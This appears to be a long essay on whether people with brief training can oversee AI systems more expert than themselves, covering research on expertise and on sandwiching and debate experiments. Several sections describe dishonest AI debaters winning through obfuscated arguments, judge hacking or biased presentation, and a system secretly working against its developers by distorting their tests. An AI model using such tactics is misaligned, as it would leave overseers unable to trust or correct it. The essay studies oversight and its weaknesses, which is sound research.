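This is poor preparation for judging experts, because sham experts also use plausible phrases. An interactional expert would probably notice a term that nobody in the field uses. But someone who claims to recognise a word won't necessarily make a bad decision.

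Nebel's *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* describes an experiment in which Hong, Son and Kim asked three groups to diagnose common illnesses from descriptions of symptoms. One group had only the descriptions. Another first studied a sheet listing illnesses and their typical symptoms, then had to give it back. A third could keep the same sheet throughout. The people who kept the sheet were the most accurate. Those who gave it back were less accurate than the people who had never seen it, and they were the most overconfident. When the researchers offered the people who gave it back more information about the patients, they felt little need for it.

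The two groups with the sheet had received the same information but differed in whether they had to rely on their memory of it. This suggests that an overseer with brief training should keep the reference material open.

### Texts that are easy to read

Collins warned that readers of his clear explanations might feel they knew as much physics as he did. Psychologists call a related tendency the easiness effect. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues studied it in *The seduction of easiness* (2012), which examines how the presentation of science affects how much laypeople rely on their own evaluation of it.

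In a later experiment, Scharrer's team recruited 73 German adults with an average age of 34 and varied educational backgrounds. Participants agreed more with scientific claims, and were more confident in their own verdicts, after reading articles written for the public than after reading those written for experts. Alex Fradera, who described the experiment for the British Psychological Society, says light, accessible reporting can discourage readers from consulting an expert.

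Some of that extra confidence may be reasonable, since a person who has understood an article is better able to judge it than one who has not. But writers often make an article easier to understand by leaving out exceptions and doubtful steps. Readers cannot see what is missing, and they feel able to judge the article partly because of these omissions.

The effect has limits. In one experiment, an easy text made people rely more on their own judgement only if they already agreed with its claim. When researchers gave 1,467 people short summaries of research, easier wording did not make the text or its author seem more trustworthy. The University of Cologne warns, however, that simplified videos can seem more credible than they should and make viewers more confident in their own judgement. In an experiment with such videos, showing people a warning video beforehand did not reduce this effect.

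An overseer can ask an AI system to explain any plan in simple language, and this may be the only way to follow it. But the feeling of having understood the plan is then weak evidence that it is sound.

### Knowing which kind of expert to ask

People seem to need much less training to work out which field a question belongs to. Rainer Bromme and Eva Thomm took topics from articles in *Science* and *Nature* and asked university students to judge the relevance of experts from various disciplines to each one. They then compared the students' judgements with publication data on the articles. WAMC's *We may not need an electorate of scientists* (2016) reports that the 98 undergraduates were quite good at this even without specialist knowledge, and that children in elementary school have a fair idea of which experts know what.

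This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on experts, though it covers only the first step, choosing the right field. The patient with the leaking valve already knows to ask a heart surgeon and has to choose between two. The students' skill would also have been less useful in the Bendectin lawsuits, where several fields were clearly relevant.

### Failing to recognise someone better

In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, Dunning describes work he did with Jeremy Cone on how well people judge others more skilled than themselves. Participants took a test of logical reasoning, then looked at other students' completed tests and estimated how many answers each student had got right. They recognised the poor performers, such as a student with 4 correct answers out of 20. But on average they thought a student with a perfect score had got only 12 or 13 right. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates did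 not make them more accurate.

Dunning's explanation is that people compare someone else's answers with their own. Suppose a judge would get 12 of the 20 questions right and marks every test that way:

- A student with a perfect score agrees with the judge on 12 questions and differs on 8, so the judge gives them 12.
- A student with 4 correct answers will differ from the judge on most questions, and will get a low mark.
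- A student who gives exactly the judge's answers, including the 8 mistakes, will get 20.

Collins's marking in 2015 fits this pattern, since he gave his own answers higher marks than the physicists'. Training could help. In the example, if the judge learned enough to get 16 questions right, the perfect student's mark would rise to 16. But the highest mark would still go to whoever shared the judge's mistakes, until the judge knew everything.

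A perfect score is the hardest to estimate fairly, because any error has to be an underestimate. That can't fully explain the results, because participants could have overestimated the student with 4 correct answers by as much as 16 and did not. The results support Collins and Evans's view that technical knowledge is better for judging people who know less than for judging people who know more. But the participants were looking at completed tests, and a student who explained an answer might have changed some minds. Two strong students who had worked separately would also have agreed with each other on the 8 questions that the judge got wrong, which a judge who compared the students could have noticed.

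Earlier work had shown that weak performers have particular trouble judging other people's work. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment in which students took a grammar test and later saw how others had answered it. The best quarter first thought they had done better than 69.5% of their peers, and raised this to 79.7% after seeing the other answers. The worst quarter thought they had done better than 60.5%, and did not lower this estimate after seeing better work. They also graded the other students' answers less accurately.

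Critics have argued that the gap between poor performers' scores and their self-ratings is partly a statistical effect, because people who score very badly have often been unlucky. Dunning answers that correcting for unreliable test scores makes very little difference. Burson, Larrick and Klayman found in 2006 that the best performers were the ones who misjudged their standing on tasks that seemed difficult. Dunning objects that they used mainly trivia questions, on which people can tell that they don't know the answer. This dispute is about how people rate themselves, so it does not affect the finding that the weaker students were worse at grading others.

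### Half an hour with the web

GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, provides a rough measure of what clever people can do by reading. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, and tried to make them impossible to solve with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, after spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions on which they later recognised clear mistakes.

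Guessing alone would give 25%. If people guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, the outsiders knew the answer to

(0.34 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.12,

or 12% of the questions, while the specialists knew 53%.

Levy suggested that choosing between finished answers may take less expertise than producing one. The outsiders had four finished answers to choose from, which helped them very little. But nobody was arguing for any of the answers, and the outsiders could not ask a specialist. The question writers also set out to defeat this kind of reader, so the gap between experts and outsiders would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, is unsuitable for measuring the gap because its compilers kept only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

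AI models have since outscored the specialists on these questions, but the human scores are still good evidence that half an hour of intelligent reading is a poor substitute for training in a field.

### Training that helped

A short lesson can improve both skill and self-knowledge if it covers all of a small task. Dunning describes an experiment with 140 people who tried a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the player must choose which to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

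The quarter of participants with the lowest scores thought they had done better than 55% of the others, but the true figure was 12%. After a 20-minute lesson in how to solve the puzzle, they lowered their estimate by 19 points. They could now see their mistakes because they had learned a method that works every time. Before the lesson, eight people had applied the same wrong rule throughout and got all ten puzzles wrong. They thought on average that they had got 8.3 right, almost as many as the 8.9 estimated by the 28 people with perfect scores.

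General knowledge of science also seems to help, mainly with spotting errors. Dunning reports that, in Patton and Dunning, people who scored higher on a science quiz were somewhat better at recognising true scientific headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones. The study did not assign people to learn science, so something else about the high scorers may explain the difference.

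Other courses have improved people's judgement by teaching them to check sources or express doubt, rather than teaching the subjects they would have to judge. In a 2022 study by Sam Wineburg and colleagues, 271 high-school students took six 50-minute lessons in which they learned to leave an unfamiliar website and find out what others said about it, as professional fact-checkers do. They became better at judging credibility than 228 students in ordinary classes. In forecasting tournaments funded by US intelligence agencies, volunteers who took less than an hour of training in probability made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers in each of four years.

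Instruction in court has had less success. New Jersey judges began telling jurors about research on the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. In 2015, Athan Papailiou and two colleagues tested the new instruction on 335 mock jurors, who watched a 35-minute murder trial. Jurors who heard the instruction convicted less often. But they discounted strong identifications as much as weak ones, so the instruction made them more suspicious but no better at telling good evidence from bad.

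Almost half of US federal judges attended an intensive economics programme between 1976 and 1999. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that these judges later used more economic language in their opinions and ruled against regulators more often. The course clearly influenced them, but there is no agreed set of right answers for checking whether their rulings improved.

### How close any of this comes to immersion

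The lessons helped when they taught people a complete method for a narrow task or a habit of looking beyond their own opinion, but did harm when they outlined a subject and left people to judge things the outline did not cover. Someone who knows part of a subject can be an excellent judge of that part. Dunning cites a study in which first-year nursing students watched recordings of themselves dressing a wound. They noticed 92% of the errors with gloves that their instructors saw, but only 24% of those with cleaning solutions and 15% of those with swabs, and they could not have learned from the recordings that they were missing most of the swab errors.

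Caputo and Dunning asked psychology graduate students to criticise the methods of four studies. Even with their training, the students did not account for the flaws they had missed when they judged how well they had done. Once the researchers pointed out those flaws, the students lowered their opinion of their skills, except for the skills they used in their own research.

Immersion provides that kind of correction continually, because practitioners can tell a newcomer like Collins when he has misunderstood something. Ballantyne and colleagues, who cite his work on tacit knowledge, argue that beginners become competent through support from other people, including teaching, exercises and criticism. Time spent working alone does not replace that support. Amateur mathematicians have spent decades trying to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked straightedge,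 although a nineteenth-century proof shows that this is impossible.

None of these experiments compared a short course with years of immersion on the same choice between experts. The nearest comparison is still the 2015 test, in which Collins did much better than the three astronomers.

Long experience does not remove overconfidence either. In research publicised by the John Templeton Foundation, Han and Dunning compared experts in climate science, statistics and investment with non-experts. The experts were less overconfident overall, but when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts.

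## Experiments with people judging AI systems that know more than they do

The outsiders who tried GPQA were given answers to choose from, but nobody argued for any of them. Since 2022, researchers have run experiments in which an AI system argues for an answer and someone who knows less about the subject decides whether to believe it. These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, which seeks ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

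### Sandwiching

If an AI system knows more than anyone else about a question, nobody can check whether a person judged its answer correctly. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to run experiments that avoids this problem. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than ordinary people but not as well as specialists. The ordinary people supervise the model without help from the specialists, who check the result only at the end. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

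Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, but also plenty of outdated and discredited research. A group without medical training would try to get consistently good advice from it. They could question or retrain the model, but not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Once the group was satisfied, doctors would grade the advice. If a method kept passing this test on the first attempt across many different tasks, people would have some reason to use it where no specialist can check the result.

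Bowman, Hyun and colleagues carried out a simpler version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could only chat with the model, and the researchers marked their answers against an existing key. One group answered 100 exam questions, many of which required specialised knowledge. Another answered 100 questions about short stories, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone and 75% with the model, which scored at most 66% by itself. On the story questions, people scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, which scored at most 67% by itself. Published estimates put expert scores at 90% or more on both tests.

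The participants were also overconfident. On exam questions where the group's pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the pooled answer was right only 81% of the time.

A person working with a model can outscore both the person alone and the model alone without judging any of the model's answers, so a higher joint score does not by itself show good supervision. Suppose people know the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guess the rest. They will score about 40% + 15% = 55%. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model gets 60% of those questions right, they will score 40% + 36% = 76%.

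In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suspect that something like this happened. They reanalysed the exam conversations and found that participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model, although people may just have talked for longer about harder questions. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the benefit will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

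### Questioning an adviser that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer themselves. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. The model was right about three of the four, and participants knew that it was right most of the time. They scored 55% before talking to it and 71% afterwards. Accepting all of its answers would have given them 75%. They caught 72 of its 192 mistakes, though in 20 of those cases the model's own messages had supported the right answer. They also rejected about 100 of its correct answers, which is more than the number of mistakes they caught. An overseer might accept that result if approving a bad answer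 were much worse than rejecting a good one.

Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but they did not score significantly higher overall (73% versus 69%).

Participants in the second experiment had much more time. Each of the 106 freelancers read AI answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online, for a total of about 16 hours. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by the same AI model. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, while the AI answers were right 75% of the time. Research also made participants more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

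In 2025 Sophie Bridgers and colleagues gave people an AI assistant for checking the factual claims of other AI systems. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They had a better sense of when to trust it if it displayed only search results and evidence.

### Why a second system might help

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has won. Each system can win by pointing out mistakes in the other's argument, so the judge only has to recognise these mistakes, whereas someone listening to a single adviser has to find them without help.

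Suppose that a system defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has a single step to check. The judge may be able to check that step even if they could never have followed the whole argument. A system with a true answer can defend it without any false steps, so if both systems argue as well as possible, the honest one should have an advantage. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduced a mathematical framework for studying when the honest system does have an advantage.

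This example assumes that the opponent can find the mistake. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators did not know. Barnes and Christiano later drew attention to what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest system can build an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the faulty step, even though the opponent knows the conclusion is false. The opponent can tell the judge only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that was sound.

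In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) propose a fix in which one system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true, but does not have to say which is false. The prover then disputes one of these estimates, and the two systems repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a claim the judge can check. If the estimator can tell that one of 100 smaller claims is false but not which one, it can give each a 99% probability of being true. The prover will then struggle to show that any of these estimates is far off.

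Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent, provided small changes in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. A long chain of steps that must all be true does not meet this condition. With 100 independent steps, raising the probability of each from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all are true from 37% to 90%.

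### Early tests of debate

In the first tests with people, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help participants answer hard reading questions. Teams led by Julian Michael and Akbir Khan had more success in 2023 and 2024 with debates about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Judges chose the right answer more often after a debate than after consultancy, in which one adviser argues for a single answer.

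Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that this advantage weakens when the judge can also read the story. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding relevant passages, which does not help a judge who has all the evidence but cannot interpret it. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weak AI models to judge stronger ones and found smaller gains on tasks where neither side had hidden information.

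### Ten topics in science and technology

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate without a hidden text. They collected 507 judgements from people on ten topics they expected most of the public to know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and pictures of black holes. Both debaters were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, the same model argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, and the participant could question it.

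One topic was supersonic aircraft. Participants first said whether they believed anyone had built one. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s. The true one was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights were not viable. Participants rated their confidence, read the debate and chose again. One debater pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976, a fact that would have been enough for any participant who remembered it to choose correctly. The other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't work yet.

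Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the participants in each condition to start with the wrong general belief, so they randomly removed responses when one group was too large. The starting scores therefore partly reflect this balancing and are weak evidence of what the public knows.

| Method | Right before | Right after | Average confidence before | Average confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
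| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% | 73% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% | 68% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53% | 57% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% | 56% | 71% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% | 63% | 76% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | 58% | 68% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 58% | 68% |

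After correcting for the number of comparisons, Carro and colleagues found significant improvements in accuracy only for the basic debate and the two kinds of vote. Of the 92 people in the basic debate condition, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed from right to wrong. Of the 80 people with a single adviser, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The single-adviser group also became much more confident.

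The debate clearly changed more minds for the better than for the worse, but it did not make these people reliable. They ended with 53 right answers out of 92 (57.6%), and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The people with a single adviser ended at 48.8%, and chance could explain the difference between the two groups' final scores. The debate group also started 10 points behind the single-adviser group, which left it more room to improve.

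The experiment also tested for transfer, meaning whether a debate on one point would improve people's answers on another. For example, someone convinced by a debate that supersonic airliners had existed might then correctly answer a question about a crash in 2000. People answered the second question correctly 58.4% of the time (95% confidence interval: 49% to 67%), which was not significantly better than chance.

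Carro and colleagues got their best result, 65.3% accuracy, by simulating votes. They put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers, giving more weight to confident ones. If such a group is equally likely to err in either direction, its verdict multiplies the odds on the answer it favours by 0.653 ÷ 0.347, or about 1.9. Confidence helped to identify the better judgements, but even people who rated their confidence at 85 or higher after a debate were right only 75% of the time. Talking to one another after the debate made almost no difference.

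The weaker AI models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges had more knowledge than the human participants. Without any debate, they were right about 80% of the time on average, so a participant would have done better to ask one of them than to judge a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Asking a weaker model works only for questions whose answers it has already learned. These models had already learned many of the answers, so they had little to gain from the debates. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

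Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps an AI judge, using programming problems and visual puzzles with answers that software can check. One model proposed an answer, a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged. In three of the five combinations of models they tried, adding the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. In those combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. They identified these as two conditions that may explain when debate helps.

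In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding it made no difference. The judges checked the answer much less often when a critique was present, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony. They had moved from judging the content to judging the source, which they had no good reason to trust. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and none involved human judges. But an objection is presumably more useful to a judge who can check it, and a person who knows some of the subject can check more objections.

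### People who already have an opinion

Participants in Carro's experiment had little reason to care about mirror molecules, but many people had made up their minds about COVID-19, the subject Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viruses than surgical ones. The AI systems could cite scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions.

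Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, at 61% before and 60% after. Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics about equally. With a single adviser, sceptics' accuracy rose from 59% to 64%, but accuracy among people with mainstream views fell from 63% to 56%, so siding with the scientific consensus did not stop a persuasive adviser from misleading them on particular claims.

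Rahman and colleagues also recorded how often an adviser who disagreed with a judge's first answer changed the judge's mind. Correct advisers persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while incorrect advisers persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. Being persuaded was therefore only weak evidence that the adviser was right, multiplying the odds by about 1.5.

These comparisons make a single adviser look worse than it might be in practice, because the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer about half the time. A system that is right 95% of the time would be a much better adviser. But the experiments with Lojban and the law suggest that people would struggle to do better than accepting all of its answers, including the 5% that are wrong.

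### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

A judge's errors do most damage when they follow a pattern. If several judges misjudge the same arguments, a majority vote cannot correct them, just as a vote among AI models cannot correct mistakes the models share. An AI system that has learned which arguments those are can steer every debate towards them. Researchers call this judge hacking, and Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that it could let dishonest debaters win. They suggested that juries of different kinds of judges might reduce the risk.

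Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation can easily influence a judge. They had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches, adding professional-sounding jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading early emphasis. They rewrote the speeches of the guilty suspect's accuser in half of the debates and those of the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half. Among 369 participants, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

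Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might influence people less. But they also told the AI systems which tricks to use, and a system trained against human judges might find better ones. Only 30% of participants could say which side had received the special treatment, and those who could were less likely to vote for that side.

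Participants were also right more often when the honest side spoke first, 63% of the time compared with 41%. But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so the stories in which the honest side went first may have been easier. A more promising finding is that people who explained their verdicts by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Nobody has yet shown that telling people to concentrate on such evidence would improve their judgements.

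The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has made errors like these a research priority. Its research agenda *Cognitive Science* covers how to design evaluations so that people's biases, limited attention and faulty reasoning do not cause systematic errors in the training of AI models. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and the difficulty of verifying work without expertise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments without intending to deceive, because some of the work has no clear standard of success and people make systematic errors when judging it.

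Juries have had only limited testing. Besides the votes among people, Carro and colleagues set up panels of AI judges and gave some of them false beliefs. In panels of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to give in during discussion than a lone judge with the wrong one. But in panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The researchers assigned the debaters the statements they argued for. A system that could choose what to argue about would be a harder test, because it could look for mistakes that the whole panel shared.

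### Did the judges' own knowledge matter?

None of these experiments taught some of the judges the subject and compared them with judges who hadn't been taught it. That would be the most direct test of whether a little competence makes someone a better overseer. A few of the researchers' other results are relevant to that question.

Recchia and colleagues asked their freelancers whether they had any medical, legal or invented-language experience. None of these made a significant difference to performance. But the answers were just yes or no, and the researchers analysed all the questions together. Medical experience gave no special advantage on the questions about law and Lojban, so averaging across all the questions could easily have hidden an effect on the medical ones.

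Some participants received a kind of training. Recchia's team gave people in the first experiment the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues, such as asking about each possible answer separately and starting a new conversation each time, but they still scored below the model. Bowman's participants saw the correct answer after every question, which should have helped them learn when to trust the model, yet their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points between the first half of the questions and the second. These results concern practice in questioning an AI system, and provide little evidence about how much knowing the subject helps.

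Carro's participants differed in one relevant piece of knowledge, whether they held the right general belief about the topic. Those who did were right 62% of the time before the basic debate and 70% afterwards, while those who didn't went from 20% to 44%. The debate narrowed the gap, but people with a false belief were still less accurate than if they had guessed. The researchers did not assign these beliefs, so people who held the right one may have differed in other ways. A single fact is also much less than a course would teach.

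Bowman's experiment also included two people with far more knowledge or skill than the rest. One got 84% of the exam questions right without help, and the other got 89% of the story questions right, apparently by reading very fast. Both scored higher than the model. The researchers left them out of the results because sandwiching requires judges who lack something the model can provide, so the published scores don't show whether the model's help made these two more or less accurate.

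## Whether taught overseers could evaluate a superhuman plan

A superhuman plan is a plan by an AI system that no human expert could have produced or can fully check unaided. The proposal to teach overseers enough of a subject to evaluate such plans rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Some people reliably judge technical work that they could not have done.
2. They can do this because checking work takes less knowledge than producing it.
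3. Teaching can give other people the same knowledge without training them to do the work.
4. That knowledge would also be enough to judge a superhuman plan.

If all four are true, overseers could decide which plans to approve without matching the systems that write them.

### Approving work that one could not have done

Reviewers and managers such as Barish are the main evidence for the first premise, though Barish was a physicist and Collins and Evans did not measure how well reviewers do the job. Reviewers and managers also work with people who can catch their mistakes. If a referee approves a bad paper, other specialists may find the mistake when they try to use the result. If a manager chooses the wrong design, engineers will probably complain before anyone finishes building it. Some of the apparent success of reviewers and managers is therefore due to the people around them. An overseer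 would have less of this help with a superhuman plan, because other people would find it just as hard to follow.

### Is checking easier than producing?

For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 divisions if each prime number is tried in turn. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. But suppose an AI system's answer is that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. This is true, but there is no pair of numbers to multiply, so someone checking by division has to try all 24 primes up to 89. The decision to approve a plan often depends on claims of this kind, for example that a drug has no dangerous side effects or that the plan leaves out nothing important.

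John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), thinks the buyer's ignorance is usually the main obstacle to outsourcing intellectual work. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. This expert at least knows the subject and tries to explain the problem. Wentworth thinks a client that ignorant is at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide the difficulties.

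His general principle is that it takes some expertise to tell experts from charlatans. With AI, the problem begins in training, because people who cannot recognise expert work cannot reliably reward it. Clients who misjudge expertise often don't know they have done so, so they cannot learn by trial and error.

Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question. Their boss is relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that a prediction of typical text is not evidence about whether the action is a good idea.

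This example also supports training overseers, because a boss who had thought about other ways models can fail would be more likely to notice the mistake. Wentworth expects someone with partial knowledge to do better than someone with less. He attributes most cases where a little knowledge does harm to overconfidence, although the experiments on beginners suggest that a little knowledge and overconfidence often occur together.

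A reviewer of the essay replied that Wentworth had not addressed the main source of hope, that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If this were mostly false, someone who had solved the alignment problem would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution. The reviewer doubts that the world is like that, but still wants people to take one step at a time and guard against deception.

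Another reply is that buyers need only parts they can check. John F. Kennedy would not have needed to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. A buyer who can divide a project into parts with visible results, and pay only for the parts that work, can leave the methods to others. This reply is good when failures are visible and tolerable, but less useful when the result will take decades to appear or the first failure would be a disaster. Somebody also has to know that the parts will add up to what the buyer wanted.

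Some invented numbers show how much partial knowledge might help. Suppose 30% of plans contain one serious flaw, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the plan. An overseer who can follow 40% of a plan, and notices 90% of the flaws in that part, will catch 36% of the flawed plans. If this overseer finds nothing wrong with a plan, the chance that it has a flaw falls from 30% to about 22%. If training lets the overseer follow 80% of the plan, the chance falls to about 11% instead.

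But the flaws in a superhuman plan are more likely to be in the parts that are new to everyone. If a trained overseer can follow 80% of the plan, but that part contains only 20% of the flaws, finding nothing wrong there lowers the chance of a flaw only to 26%.

### Learning a subject that nobody practises

The last two premises assume that overseers have someone to learn the relevant expertise from. A plan may combine methods that people already use, and overseers can then spend time with those people. But if the system has invented a method, no human community practises or discusses it, so on Collins and Evans's account nobody can become an interactional expert in it.

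The overseer could still ask the AI system to explain the method, and unlike most physicists, it would answer questions for as long as anyone liked. But Collins learned from many people who disagreed with one another, and their doubts helped him question Barish. An overseer who learns only from the system that wrote the plan will also learn its mistakes and may never hear the objections. Other AI systems could raise some objections, but they are likely to share some of the mistakes.

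Insiders' knowledge of whom to trust is even harder to replace. Gravitational-wave physicists ignored Weber's paper because they had watched him and his critics for many years. People who use one AI model every day may also learn where it tends to go wrong, but developers often replace their models, and those lessons may not apply to the next one. Overseers would also be judging a planner more expert than they are, and in that position technical knowledge is more useful for finding faults than for giving approval.

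### Examining the system as well as the plan

An overseer who cannot judge a plan directly can look at how it was produced. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation, and he calls judging the output itself output-focused evaluation. For example, readers who want to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine its contents, or they can ask about the professors who wrote it and how they worked. Most real judgements use both approaches, and the process matters more when the output is hard to judge.

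The distinction resembles the one between judging what an expert says and judging the expert. But developers can examine an AI system in ways that nobody can examine a surgeon. They can run it on thousands of tasks with known answers, change the conditions and study its internal workings. Carlsmith describes the aim as understanding how a system's behaviour carries over from work that people can evaluate well to work that they can't. That understanding is probably the closest thing overseers have to insiders' knowledge of their colleagues.

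The evidence may be harder to get, though. Carlsmith points out that researchers often have good reason to think a colleague is honestly trying to do good work, and that this may be harder to establish for an AI system. A system that was secretly working against its developers could also distort the results of their tests. Studying the process also takes expertise in AI, and an overseer who had taken a course in vaccines would be a novice at that too.

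Carlsmith also divides research into three groups by how people evaluate it. In the first, researchers try to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In the second, which includes biology and physics, they rely on experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. In the third, which he calls conceptual research and which includes philosophy and thinking about the long-term future, they can only think and argue. He considers the human record in conceptual research fairly weak, and is much more hopeful about having AI systems do the other two kinds.

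Carlsmith's essay is mostly about AI systems as good as the best human experts, which he thinks would be substantially easier to oversee than superhuman ones. A large team of untrained online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the job and listened to AI systems debate it. Carlsmith suggests that human string theorists might struggle similarly to evaluate superhuman research in their own field.

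### How people checked a proof they did not understand

In mathematics, people can now check some work that they do not understand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

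Alpöge released the claimed proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, rather than as a paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking.

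The next day, the people who develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

1. Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
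3. Two independent programs had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

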